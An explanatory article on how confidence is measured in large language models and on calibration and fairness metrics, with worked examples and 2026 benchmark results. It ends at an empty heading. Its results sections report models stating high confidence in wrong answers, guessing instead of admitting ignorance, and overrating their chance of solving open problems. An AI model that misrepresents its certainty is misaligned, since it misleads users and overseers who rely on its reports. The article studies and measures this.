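# How confidence in large language models relates to error and bias in their explanations and feedback

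## What do confidence, error and bias mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its confidence is any number or phrase meant to show how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers measure confidence because models make mistakes in fluent, assured prose, and readers who cannot check an answer need some other sign that it may be wrong. Models also explain their answers, comment on people's work and give advice. They can therefore give reasons for a wrong answer, and either the answer or the reasons may treat some groups of people differently from others. The word "confidence" covers four quite different measurements, and whether it helps readers notice these problems depends partly on which one is meant.

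### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token: .44 for "all", .33 for "the", and smaller values for the rest. The software then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Once "all" has been added, the probability that the next token is "the" rises to .77.

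A language model turns text into probabilities by computing long lists of numbers, layer after layer. These are its activations, which many papers call hidden states, and they hold much more information than the output shows. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to models that accept images and asked for a one-word answer on whether an object, such as a blue sphere, was present. The researchers could also use the activations to recover the sphere's material and the colours of other objects in the scene, neither of which the models had been asked about.

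### Four ways to obtain a confidence value

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gave different answers to the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" under identical instructions. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. The model sometimes gave this correct answer and sometimes gave G12D, a different mutation.

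Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer as it produces them. Suppose the model writes "KRAS G12C" as three tokens with probabilities .95, .90 and .60. Multiplying them gives .51. Many researchers prefer the geometric mean, here .80, because it does not penalise long answers. Both figures are lowered mostly by the last token, where the model could have written D instead of C.

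Sampling agreement is how often a model gives the same answer, in meaning, when asked the same question repeatedly. If six of ten samples are G12C and four are G12D, agreement on G12C is .6. Deciding which answers are the same is the hard part, because one answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy to deal with this. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over alternatives. It is zero when there is only one alternative and largest when all are equally likely. Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings instead of wordings, so a high value means low confidence.

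OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind the method, set out the steps in a post with the same title as the paper:

1. Sample several answers; five or so are enough.
2. Compute the probability of each from its tokens, adjusting for length.
3. Find the answers that share a meaning. Two answers do if each one implies the other, a check that a second language model can make.
4. Add up the probabilities within each group.
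5. Compute the entropy over the groups.

A simpler variant counts the answers with each meaning and needs no token probabilities. For the ten samples above, it gives −(.6 ln .6 + .4 ln .4), or about .67, close to the maximum of .69 for two meanings. Ten answers with the same meaning would give zero. The grouping can go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put the year and the full date in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful. OATML estimated that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as simply asking the question.

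Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. For the drug question, it might write "95 percent". Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected 15,000 such ratings from small models in the Qwen2.5 family, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. The same models could also choose to answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer, losing two for a wrong one and getting nothing for a pass. At 90 percent confidence, answering is worth 0.7 points on average, so a model that acted on its stated confidence would answer whenever its rating was 90 or higher. The models passed in 26.8 percent of those cases.

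The remaining method uses a probe, a simple model that learns to predict some property from another model's activations. Researchers collect activations on many questions, mark which ones the model got right, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. On the drug question it might return .55. An internal correctness signal is a pattern in the activations that allows such a prediction. What a probe measures depends on the labels it learned from. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer was right. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a correctness probe did worse on kinds of questions absent from its training data. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that it does not show the model uses that information to produce its answer.

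### Who can measure what

Stated confidence and the counting form of sampling agreement require only the text a model writes. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them. A probe needs the model's activations, which in practice means using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 confidence methods for medical consultation, 11 that work from text alone and 16 that need access to a model's internals.

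Outside researchers have few ways to measure confidence in the leading commercial models. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, could obtain neither token probabilities nor activations from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning models, Google had disabled them in the Gemini 3 series, and Anthropic had never offered them. However, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported getting some token probabilities from GPT-5.1, though other models in the GPT-5 series returned error messages. Almost everything outside researchers learn about activations comes from open-weight models, and it may not hold for the products most people use.

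### Why the four values disagree

For the drug question, confidence in a single answer ranged from .51 to .95 depending on the method. These numbers are illustrative, but such disagreement is normal because the methods measure different things. Token probability measures how likely the model is to produce one exact wording after a specific stretch of text. Sampling agreement measures how often the model gives the same answer across repeated samples. A probe's output depends on how closely the model's activations resemble those from earlier right and wrong answers. Stated confidence is text that the model generates token by token, like the rest of its output.

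Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a language model has no direct access to its own token probabilities, so the confidence it states is not guaranteed to match them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that the activations behind the stated number carry information about the answer that token probabilities lack, so the number is not arbitrary.

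The gap between a model's stated confidence and a probe's output can be very large. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of .086 between the two, where 1 would mean that both ranked the questions in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for large ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work, also on small models, in which probes partly separated right answers from wrong ones on questions where stated confidence did hardly better than chance.

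A single method can give different confidence values for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open-weight models fixed and changed only the text before them. The answers had an average token probability of .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. A token probability is therefore close to meaningless without its prompt, and a statement such as "the model was 73 percent confident" is incomplete unless it includes the prompt.

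Agreement among the methods doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change with the random draw, such as the changing answers about Sotorasib. They separate these from errors a model repeats every time, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception. Repeated errors produce high agreement between samples, and semantic entropy is not designed to detect them.

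### Error, and three things called bias

An error is an answer that does not match the facts. "The target is KRAS G12D" and "it may be KRAS G12D, but check this" contain the same error if the target is something else, but the second includes a hedge, a word or phrase that signals doubt. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would reserve the term hallucination for confident errors, meaning false information without suitable qualification. They want the doubt a model expresses to match its internal uncertainty, so that "I am confident" would mean the model is likely to give the same answer again. A model that met this standard could still be confidently wrong if it kept giving the same false answer.

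Bias has at least three meanings in this field, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses.

Social bias is a systematic difference in a model's output or performance that is tied to a social group. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may learn to link professors only with male pronouns.

Cue bias is a shift toward an answer caused by a hint that carries no evidence. Suppose someone with no knowledge of pharmacology adds "I think it's G12D" to the drug question, and the share of G12D answers rises from four in ten to eight in ten. That rise is cue bias because the remark added no information about the drug. If the person had guessed G12C instead, the same bias would have produced more correct answers.

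A statistical lean is a tendency to err in one direction on average, like a thermometer that reads two degrees high. It doesn't have to involve a social group or a hint. Overconfidence, which is average confidence above average accuracy, is one example. Kim and Kang found another in questions that a model had got wrong. The model's stated confidence in its own wrong answer was .044 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its stated confidence in another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not identify who had written either one. This could fairly be called a bias toward the model's own answers, but it has no bearing on how a model treats women or minorities.

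Error and social bias can each occur without the other. G12D is wrong, but it favours no group. A model that continues "The professor said that" with "he" makes no factual error, since the professor is imaginary and may well be a man, but if it writes "he" almost every time, its output is biased. Social bias is also harder to see than error, because a fact-checker can find an error in a single answer, while the pronoun pattern appears only when someone compares many. Confidence values apply to single answers, so they are better suited to finding errors than social bias.

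### Reasoning text, explanations and feedback

Most confidence measurements concern answers a few words long. People usually receive more than that, and the position of the extra text matters.

Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. Because each token depends on the ones before it, these steps can change the answer. An explanation is any text offered as the reason for an answer. Reasoning text can serve as an explanation, but a model can also answer first and explain afterwards. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it and is itself influenced by the answer. For example, once a model has written "G12D" as its answer, it continues from that text, and a likely continuation is a justification of G12D.

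Feedback is commentary addressed to a person about their work or words. If a student wrongly writes that Sotorasib targets G12D and a model replies "Correct, and clearly put", the model endorses the student's mistake. Feedback also contains praise, tone and suggestions for what to do next. Much of this has no right answer to check against, but it can still differ by social group.

Measuring confidence in longer text takes extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on short biographies of 21 people, written by GPT-4. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a model generate questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over the new answers together with the original claim. They averaged the results across a claim's questions to get its score. This procedure can flag a doubtful date or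 job title in an explanation, but it can't assess a sentence of encouragement that makes no factual claim.

Two claims connect confidence with error and bias in a model's explanations and feedback. The first is that confidence signals error, so wrong answers tend to have lower confidence values than right ones. The second is that confident errors bring biased content into advice. For this to happen, the content has to be wrong, the model has to present it confidently, and the error has to affect social groups differently. The first claim could hold for most errors but fail for these, because a model may repeat a stereotype learned from its training text each time someone asks, and so may not show low confidence in it.

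## How is confidence compared with error and bias?

To test whether confidence signals error, researchers collect many answers, record a confidence value for each, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then check calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 60 percent confidence to every right answer and 50 percent to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated.

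*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence on every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure of calibration. Researchers compute it in three steps:

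1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and so on.
2. In each bin, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers.

As a formula, with n_b answers in bin b and N answers in total:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

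Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 95 percent confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 65 percent confidence, of which 30 are right. Its accuracy is 80 percent in the first group and 60 percent in the second, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 and 5 percentage points. Because the groups are the same size, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the simple average of these gaps, which is 10 percentage points, or .10.

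Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins used to compute it. For one set of 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of .050 for a probe when they used 15 bins and .034 when they used ten. ECE also varies more between samples when each contains fewer answers. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) repeatedly drew samples from a set of 771 sentences and computed one model's ECE on each. The standard deviation was .038 for samples of 50 and .008 for samples of 500. A difference of a few hundredths between two social groups with few answers each may therefore be noise.

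A model with a low ECE can also have poor discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with a reward for calibrated stated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy. When the researchers moved from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1 percent and average confidence by only 9.7 percent.

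### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 80 percent confidence, a right answer adds .04 to the sum and a wrong one adds .64. Lower scores are better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses .1875 as a reference point, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25 percent confidence each time.

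The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true chance that it is right. If that chance is 70 percent, reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of .21, and overstating it as 90 percent gives a worse one of .25.

The score combines three quantities:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is calibration error, squared and averaged over bins, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is how far accuracy varies from bin to bin, and it is high when confidence sorts answers well. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it depends only on how many answers are right. (With bins, the formula is exact only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence.)

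Ghosh and colleagues used this breakdown to compare stated confidence with sampling agreement on the 842 questions. Stated confidence had a lower ECE (.037 against .070), but half the resolution (.032 against .064) and a worse Brier score (.171 against .147). The models were right on about 28 percent of the questions, and their stated confidence, which the researchers converted from phrases to probabilities, mostly stayed close to that figure. Confidence that stays near the average accuracy can have a low ECE even if it is a poor guide to which answers are right.

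### AUROC and MacroCE

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and .5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model's right answers have confidence values of .9, .8 and .6 and its wrong answers have .7 and .6. There are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher value in four of them and ties in one, so AUROC is 4.5/6, or .75. Halving all five values would leave AUROC at .75, because only their order matters. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration.

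AUROC matters to anyone who wants to send doubtful answers to a human. Grimbly tested seven models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. With token probability as the confidence measure, AUROC was .82 in English and .60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6 percent of the African-language questions. Recalibrating the confidence values without changing their order could not raise that share.

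The language gap is hard to interpret because a difference in AUROC between two groups may come from weaker confidence signals or simply from harder questions. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level seen in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared, because confidence also ranked answers poorly on hard English questions. When he instead compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, although the models were still less accurate in the African languages.

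MacroCE, or macro-average calibration error, measures how far confidence is from 100 percent on right answers and from 0 on wrong ones. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, proposed it because ECE lets overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. It gives equal weight to the two kinds of answer, however rare one of them is:

MacroCE = ½ × [(1 − average confidence when right) + average confidence when wrong]

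The equal weighting matters for accurate models. A model that is right 90 times in 100 and always states 100 percent confidence has a Brier score of .10, which looks good. Its MacroCE is .5, the same as that of a model that always states any other fixed confidence.

Si and colleagues adjusted a question-answering system's confidence using temperature scaling, a standard correction that changes all of a model's probabilities with a single number. In one version, ECE fell from .482 to .027, while MacroCE barely changed, from .442 to .444. The correction brought confidence close to average accuracy but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

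MacroCE's formula rewards exaggerated confidence. If a model is right half the time overall, it can lower its expected MacroCE by stating 100 percent confidence in an answer that has a 60 percent chance of being right. A low MacroCE is good evidence that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the stated confidence matches the chance of being right.

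### Two groups with the same confidence

None of these four measures accounts for social groups. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions about men and 100 about women, all at 80 percent confidence. It gets 90 right for men and 70 for women.

| Measure | Men | Women | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .90 | .70 | .80 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −.10 | +.10 | 0 |
| ECE | .10 | .10 | 0 |
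| Brier score | .10 | .22 | .16 |
| AUROC | .5 | .5 | .5 |
| MacroCE | .5 | .5 | .5 |

The model is underconfident about men and overconfident about women, but the pooled ECE is 0 because all 200 answers fall in the same bin, where the two errors cancel. Computing ECE separately for men and women gives .10 for each group, but does not show that the errors have opposite signs. The signed difference in the second row, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the calibration gap, shows the direction of each error.

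The Brier score is much worse for women, but the whole difference comes from accuracy rather than calibration. Reliability is .01 and resolution is 0 in both groups, while uncertainty is .09 for men and .21 for women. AUROC and MacroCE are .5 throughout because a constant confidence value cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Cancellation also happens in real data, though usually less completely. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a pooled ECE of .073 on 1,065 decisions. The model was underconfident by .05 on the 681 decisions with three to five options and overconfident by .22 on those with 11 or more. The larger group carried the most weight in the average.

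One remedy is to require calibration within every group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses a version called multicalibration, in which the groups may overlap. Confidence must match accuracy for women, for older patients and for every other listed group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats miscalibration within groups as a measure of unfairness in its own right, based on how much outcomes differ between groups with the same score. In the medical example, answers at 80 percent confidence are right 20 percentage points more often for men than for women.

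Even separate scores can miss bias in what the answers say. Suppose all 30 wrong answers about women blame a physical illness on anxiety. Every number in the table would be the same if the 30 errors were unrelated slips, because the formulas use only confidence and whether each answer is right. Calibration scores therefore can't show whether errors lean toward a stereotype, so someone has to read the wrong answers and count how many fit it.

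### Gender-ECE

Sabir and colleagues proposed Gender-ECE to compare calibration for male and female pronouns. They gave models pairs of sentences such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him" and the same sentence with "her". The pronoun with the higher token probability counted as the model's prediction. They then computed ECE separately for sentences where the model predicted a male pronoun and those where it predicted a female one, and averaged the two:

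Gender-ECE = ½ × (ECE_male + ECE_female)

If the two groups in the medical example were male and female predictions, Gender-ECE would be .10, so it would detect the miscalibration that pooled ECE hides. But Gender-ECE is the mean of the two groups' errors and doesn't measure the gap between them, so the separate errors are more informative. Errors of .10 and .10 give the same Gender-ECE as errors of .20 and 0. On one of the test sets, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had nearly equal scores, .111 and .107, but the male and female errors were .112 and .109 for Llama and .052 and .162 for Qwen.

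Calibration error also depends on how the sentences are grouped. Suppose a model predicts "he" with 95 percent confidence in all 100 sentences, but the answer key has "he" in 50 and "she" in 50. If the sentences are grouped by prediction, all 100 count as male and the error is .45. If they are grouped by the answer key, the error is .05 for male sentences and .95 for female ones. Gemma-2-9B came close to this pattern on a test called WinoBias. Its error was larger for male pronouns under the first grouping and for female pronouns under the second. A statement that a model is "worse calibrated for women" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grouping.

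### UCerF

*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) presents UCerF, a fairness measure that accounts for a model's uncertainty. UCerF compares a model's behaviour on two sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness, and the model has to name the person the pronoun refers to, who is the nurse in both sentences.

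The calculation starts with perplexity, which is roughly the number of options the model is undecided between. With two options, it is 1 if all the probability is on one of them and 2 if they are equally likely. For k options, the steps are:

1. Certainty: c = (k − perplexity) / (k − 1), which runs from 0 to 1.
2. Desirability: D = c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong.
3. Fairness for the pair: U = 1 − ½ × |D_A − D_B|, where A and B are the two versions.

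UCerF is the average of U over all pairs, and a score of 1 means perfectly fair. Falcon-40B-Instruct answered both versions of the nurse sentence correctly. With "her", it gave the nurse 83.0 percent and the physician 1.7 percent, so D was .897. With "his", it gave them 38.6 and 37.1 percent, so D was practically 0. U was therefore .552. Equalized odds, a common fairness measure that compares error rates between groups, shows no difference in this pair because both answers are right.

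UCerF measures equal treatment, so a model that is equally sure of a wrong answer in both versions scores 1. The score therefore has to be read together with accuracy. Because UCerF takes the absolute value of the difference, it also gives the same score to a preference for the stereotype and an equally strong preference against it.

The formula has a more serious problem with sentences that have no right answer, because D then equals certainty whichever person the model chooses. Suppose a pronoun could refer to either the doctor or the nurse, and a model picks the nurse for "her" and the doctor for "his", with full certainty each time. Both values of D are 1, so U is also 1, which means the formula rates completely stereotyped behaviour as perfectly fair. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues report perplexity alongside UCerF for such sentences, and perplexity would at least show that the model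 was far too certain.

### The confidence-weighted bias score

Arronte Alvarez and Fincham (2026), in *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents*, asked models to label conversations between a student and an AI tutor as containing a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or neither, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Their confidence-weighted bias score is the sum of a model's errors, each weighted by the model's confidence in it. A higher score is meant to indicate a model that is less accurate and more confident in its errors.

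The published scores of 82.5, 84.1 and 82.9 are too small to be sums. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 54.3 percent of the 1,727 test conversations correctly, which leaves about 790 errors. At roughly 82 points each, those errors would add up to about 65,000. The score is listed as an average in the results table, and the values are close to the models' average confidence when wrong.

Which model looks better can depend on whether we average or sum the confidence of its errors. Ten errors at 90 percent confidence average 90 and sum to 900, while a hundred errors at 80 percent average 80 and sum to 8,000. The model with ten errors therefore looks worse by the average but better by the sum. In the medical example, the average is 80 for both men and women, although the model makes three times as many errors about women.

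A plain sum isn't ideal either, because it grows with the length of the test. Dividing the sum by the total number of answers, right and wrong, would solve both problems. In the medical example, the score would then be 8 for men and 24 for women. The published score is best read as average confidence on errors, and it should be read alongside an error rate.

### What counts as correct

All these measures require deciding which answers count as right. For a question about a drug target or a date, the right answer is a matter of fact. Tests of social bias use several different standards, and the same calibration score can mean opposite things depending on the standard.

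In the work on Gender-ECE, a pronoun counts as correct if human annotators judged it to fit the stereotype, so "accuracy" means agreement with human bias. When a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident, it picks the stereotypical pronoun 80 percent of the time. Three annotators and an expert labelled the sentences and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their agreement on GenderLex, the set that includes the lawyer sentence, was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of .51, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

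Two extreme models show why low calibration error can't establish fairness. One gives both pronouns 50 percent and picks at random. It agrees with the annotators about half the time, so its expected ECE, apart from sampling noise, is 0. The other picks the stereotypical pronoun every time with 100 percent confidence, and its ECE is also 0. The second model has the better Brier score, 0 against .25. When Sabir and colleagues recalibrated GPT-J-6B on annotated sentences, its accuracy rose from 69.2 to 76.9 percent, meaning its choices matched human stereotypes more often. They say that a well-calibrated model can still be biased.

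For the UCerF sentences that have right answers, annotators judged whether the pronoun could refer to each person, given what the sentence said. The correct answers therefore don't depend on the stereotype, and a confident error is a misreading of the sentence. In the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a widely used bias test, the passage doesn't contain enough information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown" and high confidence is appropriate only for that answer.

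In the tutoring study, a model makes an error when it gives the wrong label. The correct labels came from StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and contrasting sentences, and two annotators removed 117 conversations that did not match their labels. Calling a harmless remark a stereotype and overlooking a real one both count as errors. The score therefore measures how confident a model is when it misjudges whether a remark is biased, so a high score does not show that the model itself said anything biased.

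Some tests have no correct answer and measure only which option a model prefers. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) compared the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart, each taken as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The score is the stereotyped sentence's share of their sum, so .5 means no preference. It shows the direction of a preference, which calibration scores leave out, but averaging can hide it. Scores of .9 and .1 average to .5, although the model has a strong preference in both cases. Across ten models and seven translations of an English test, the average was always closer to .5 than in English, but the scores for individual sentences were as far from .5 as they were in English.

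## How sure are models when they are wrong?

Language models often state 80 or 90 percent confidence in wrong answers. How often they do this depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and who appears to have given the answer. Most of the evidence concerns stated confidence.

### ConfidenceBench

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so no model could have seen them in training. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered the set three times, choosing one of four options for each question and stating its chance of being right.

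Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, .103. Five models did worse than the random guesser's .1875, but even a perfectly calibrated model can do that. One that is right 69 percent of the time and always states 69 percent confidence scores .214. The last column gives a fairer comparison, the score each model would have got by always stating its own average accuracy.

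| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | .103 | .182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | .103 | .143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | .105 | .208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | .145 | .214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | .191 | .220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | .213 | .212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | .227 | .239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | .251 | .244 |
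| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | .367 | .247 |

Of the five models below the random guesser, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by giving the same confidence every time. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25 percent or above 80 percent, and they were only weakly related to whether its answers were right.

The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin, since its Brier score equals that of Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and had a standard deviation of .012 across runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence that accuracy does not ensure good calibration. They were about equally accurate, but Sonnet's confidence was informative, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was no more informative than giving the same figure for every question. The confidence ratings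 of the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, improved the most on a constant figure, but one person is too few for a human baseline.

Some of the miscalibration was underconfidence, which Opus 4.6 showed on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25 percent confidence even though they guessed right more often than that.

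### Hard questions and easy ones

A model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, which they answered correctly 58.6 percent of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, every model except one small one was underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

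Logic problems and trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty alone. A model receives a person's sex and the age that person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the chance that the true age lies within r years of the guess, where r is 1, 5, 10 or 20. US life tables supply the real chance:

P = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over every age i from guess − r to guess + r

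S_i is the probability that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the probability that someone who reaches age i dies at that age.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2 percent, but their real chance of being right was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5 percent and their real chance was 92.0 percent. Confidence rose by 46 points as the task got easier, compared with 82 points for the real chance.

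Any confidence value that responds too weakly to difficulty will produce this effect. A model that states 70 percent on every question is overconfident by 30 points on a set where it gets 40 percent right, and underconfident by 25 points on a set where it gets 95 percent right. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew with each unit of difficulty. On their measure, 0 means confidence follows difficulty exactly and 1 means it doesn't respond at all. Claude Haiku 3 scored .996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored .053. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged .168, against .732 for the six chat models, but several of the reasoning models were also newer or larger, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

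LifeEval is a narrow test, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The researchers also dropped 54 answers, across all their question sets, in which a model wrote something like "maybe" instead of following the format. These may have been among the answers the models were least sure of, though there were too few to change the averages much.

The hard-easy effect makes it risky to compare overconfidence across tests or years. As models improve, an old test becomes easier for them, and their overconfidence on it can shrink even if they are no better at spotting their own mistakes.

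### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, but hard enough work still produces severe overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it rated its chance of solving at 50 percent or more. It gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

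| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's Brier score was .351, worse than the .25 it would have scored by stating 50 percent every time. It did better at ranking its successes above its failures, with an AUROC of .714. However, the model chose its own problems and kept only those it rated at 50 percent or more, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The AUROC also rests on only nine successes, five of which came from two lines of argument that each settled several related problems. Finally, the model was predicting its success on work it had not yet done, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

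Models can also be confident in finished answers that are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examines models from six labs on questions whose evidence was hard to find. The models gave confidence scores for 167 of their wrong answers. Of these scores, 120 (72 percent) were about 80 or higher, and only 15 were below 50. The 72 percent falls to about 50 percent under a provisional re-marking that accepts more answers as right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its confidence between 90 and 100 on almost every answer, while Claude Fable 5's scores varied more.

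How often models decline to answer also shows how they handle doubt. Artificial Analysis runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience, which reports a "hallucination rate". *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that this rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it doesn't get right. The blog listed rates in June of 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 for GPT-5.5, 48 for Fable 5, 36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 for GLM-5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2 percent on an updated version of the test, the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the most accurate models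 were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

A rate of 4.2 percent is a large improvement for anyone who relies on a model for facts, but it does not measure calibration. A model could decline to answer nearly every question it would get wrong and still state 99 percent confidence in its few remaining errors. Models released after 2025 are clearly still overconfident on hard problems, but the size of that overconfidence has varied too much to assume that a figure such as nine points applies to Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2.

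### Confidence that points the wrong way

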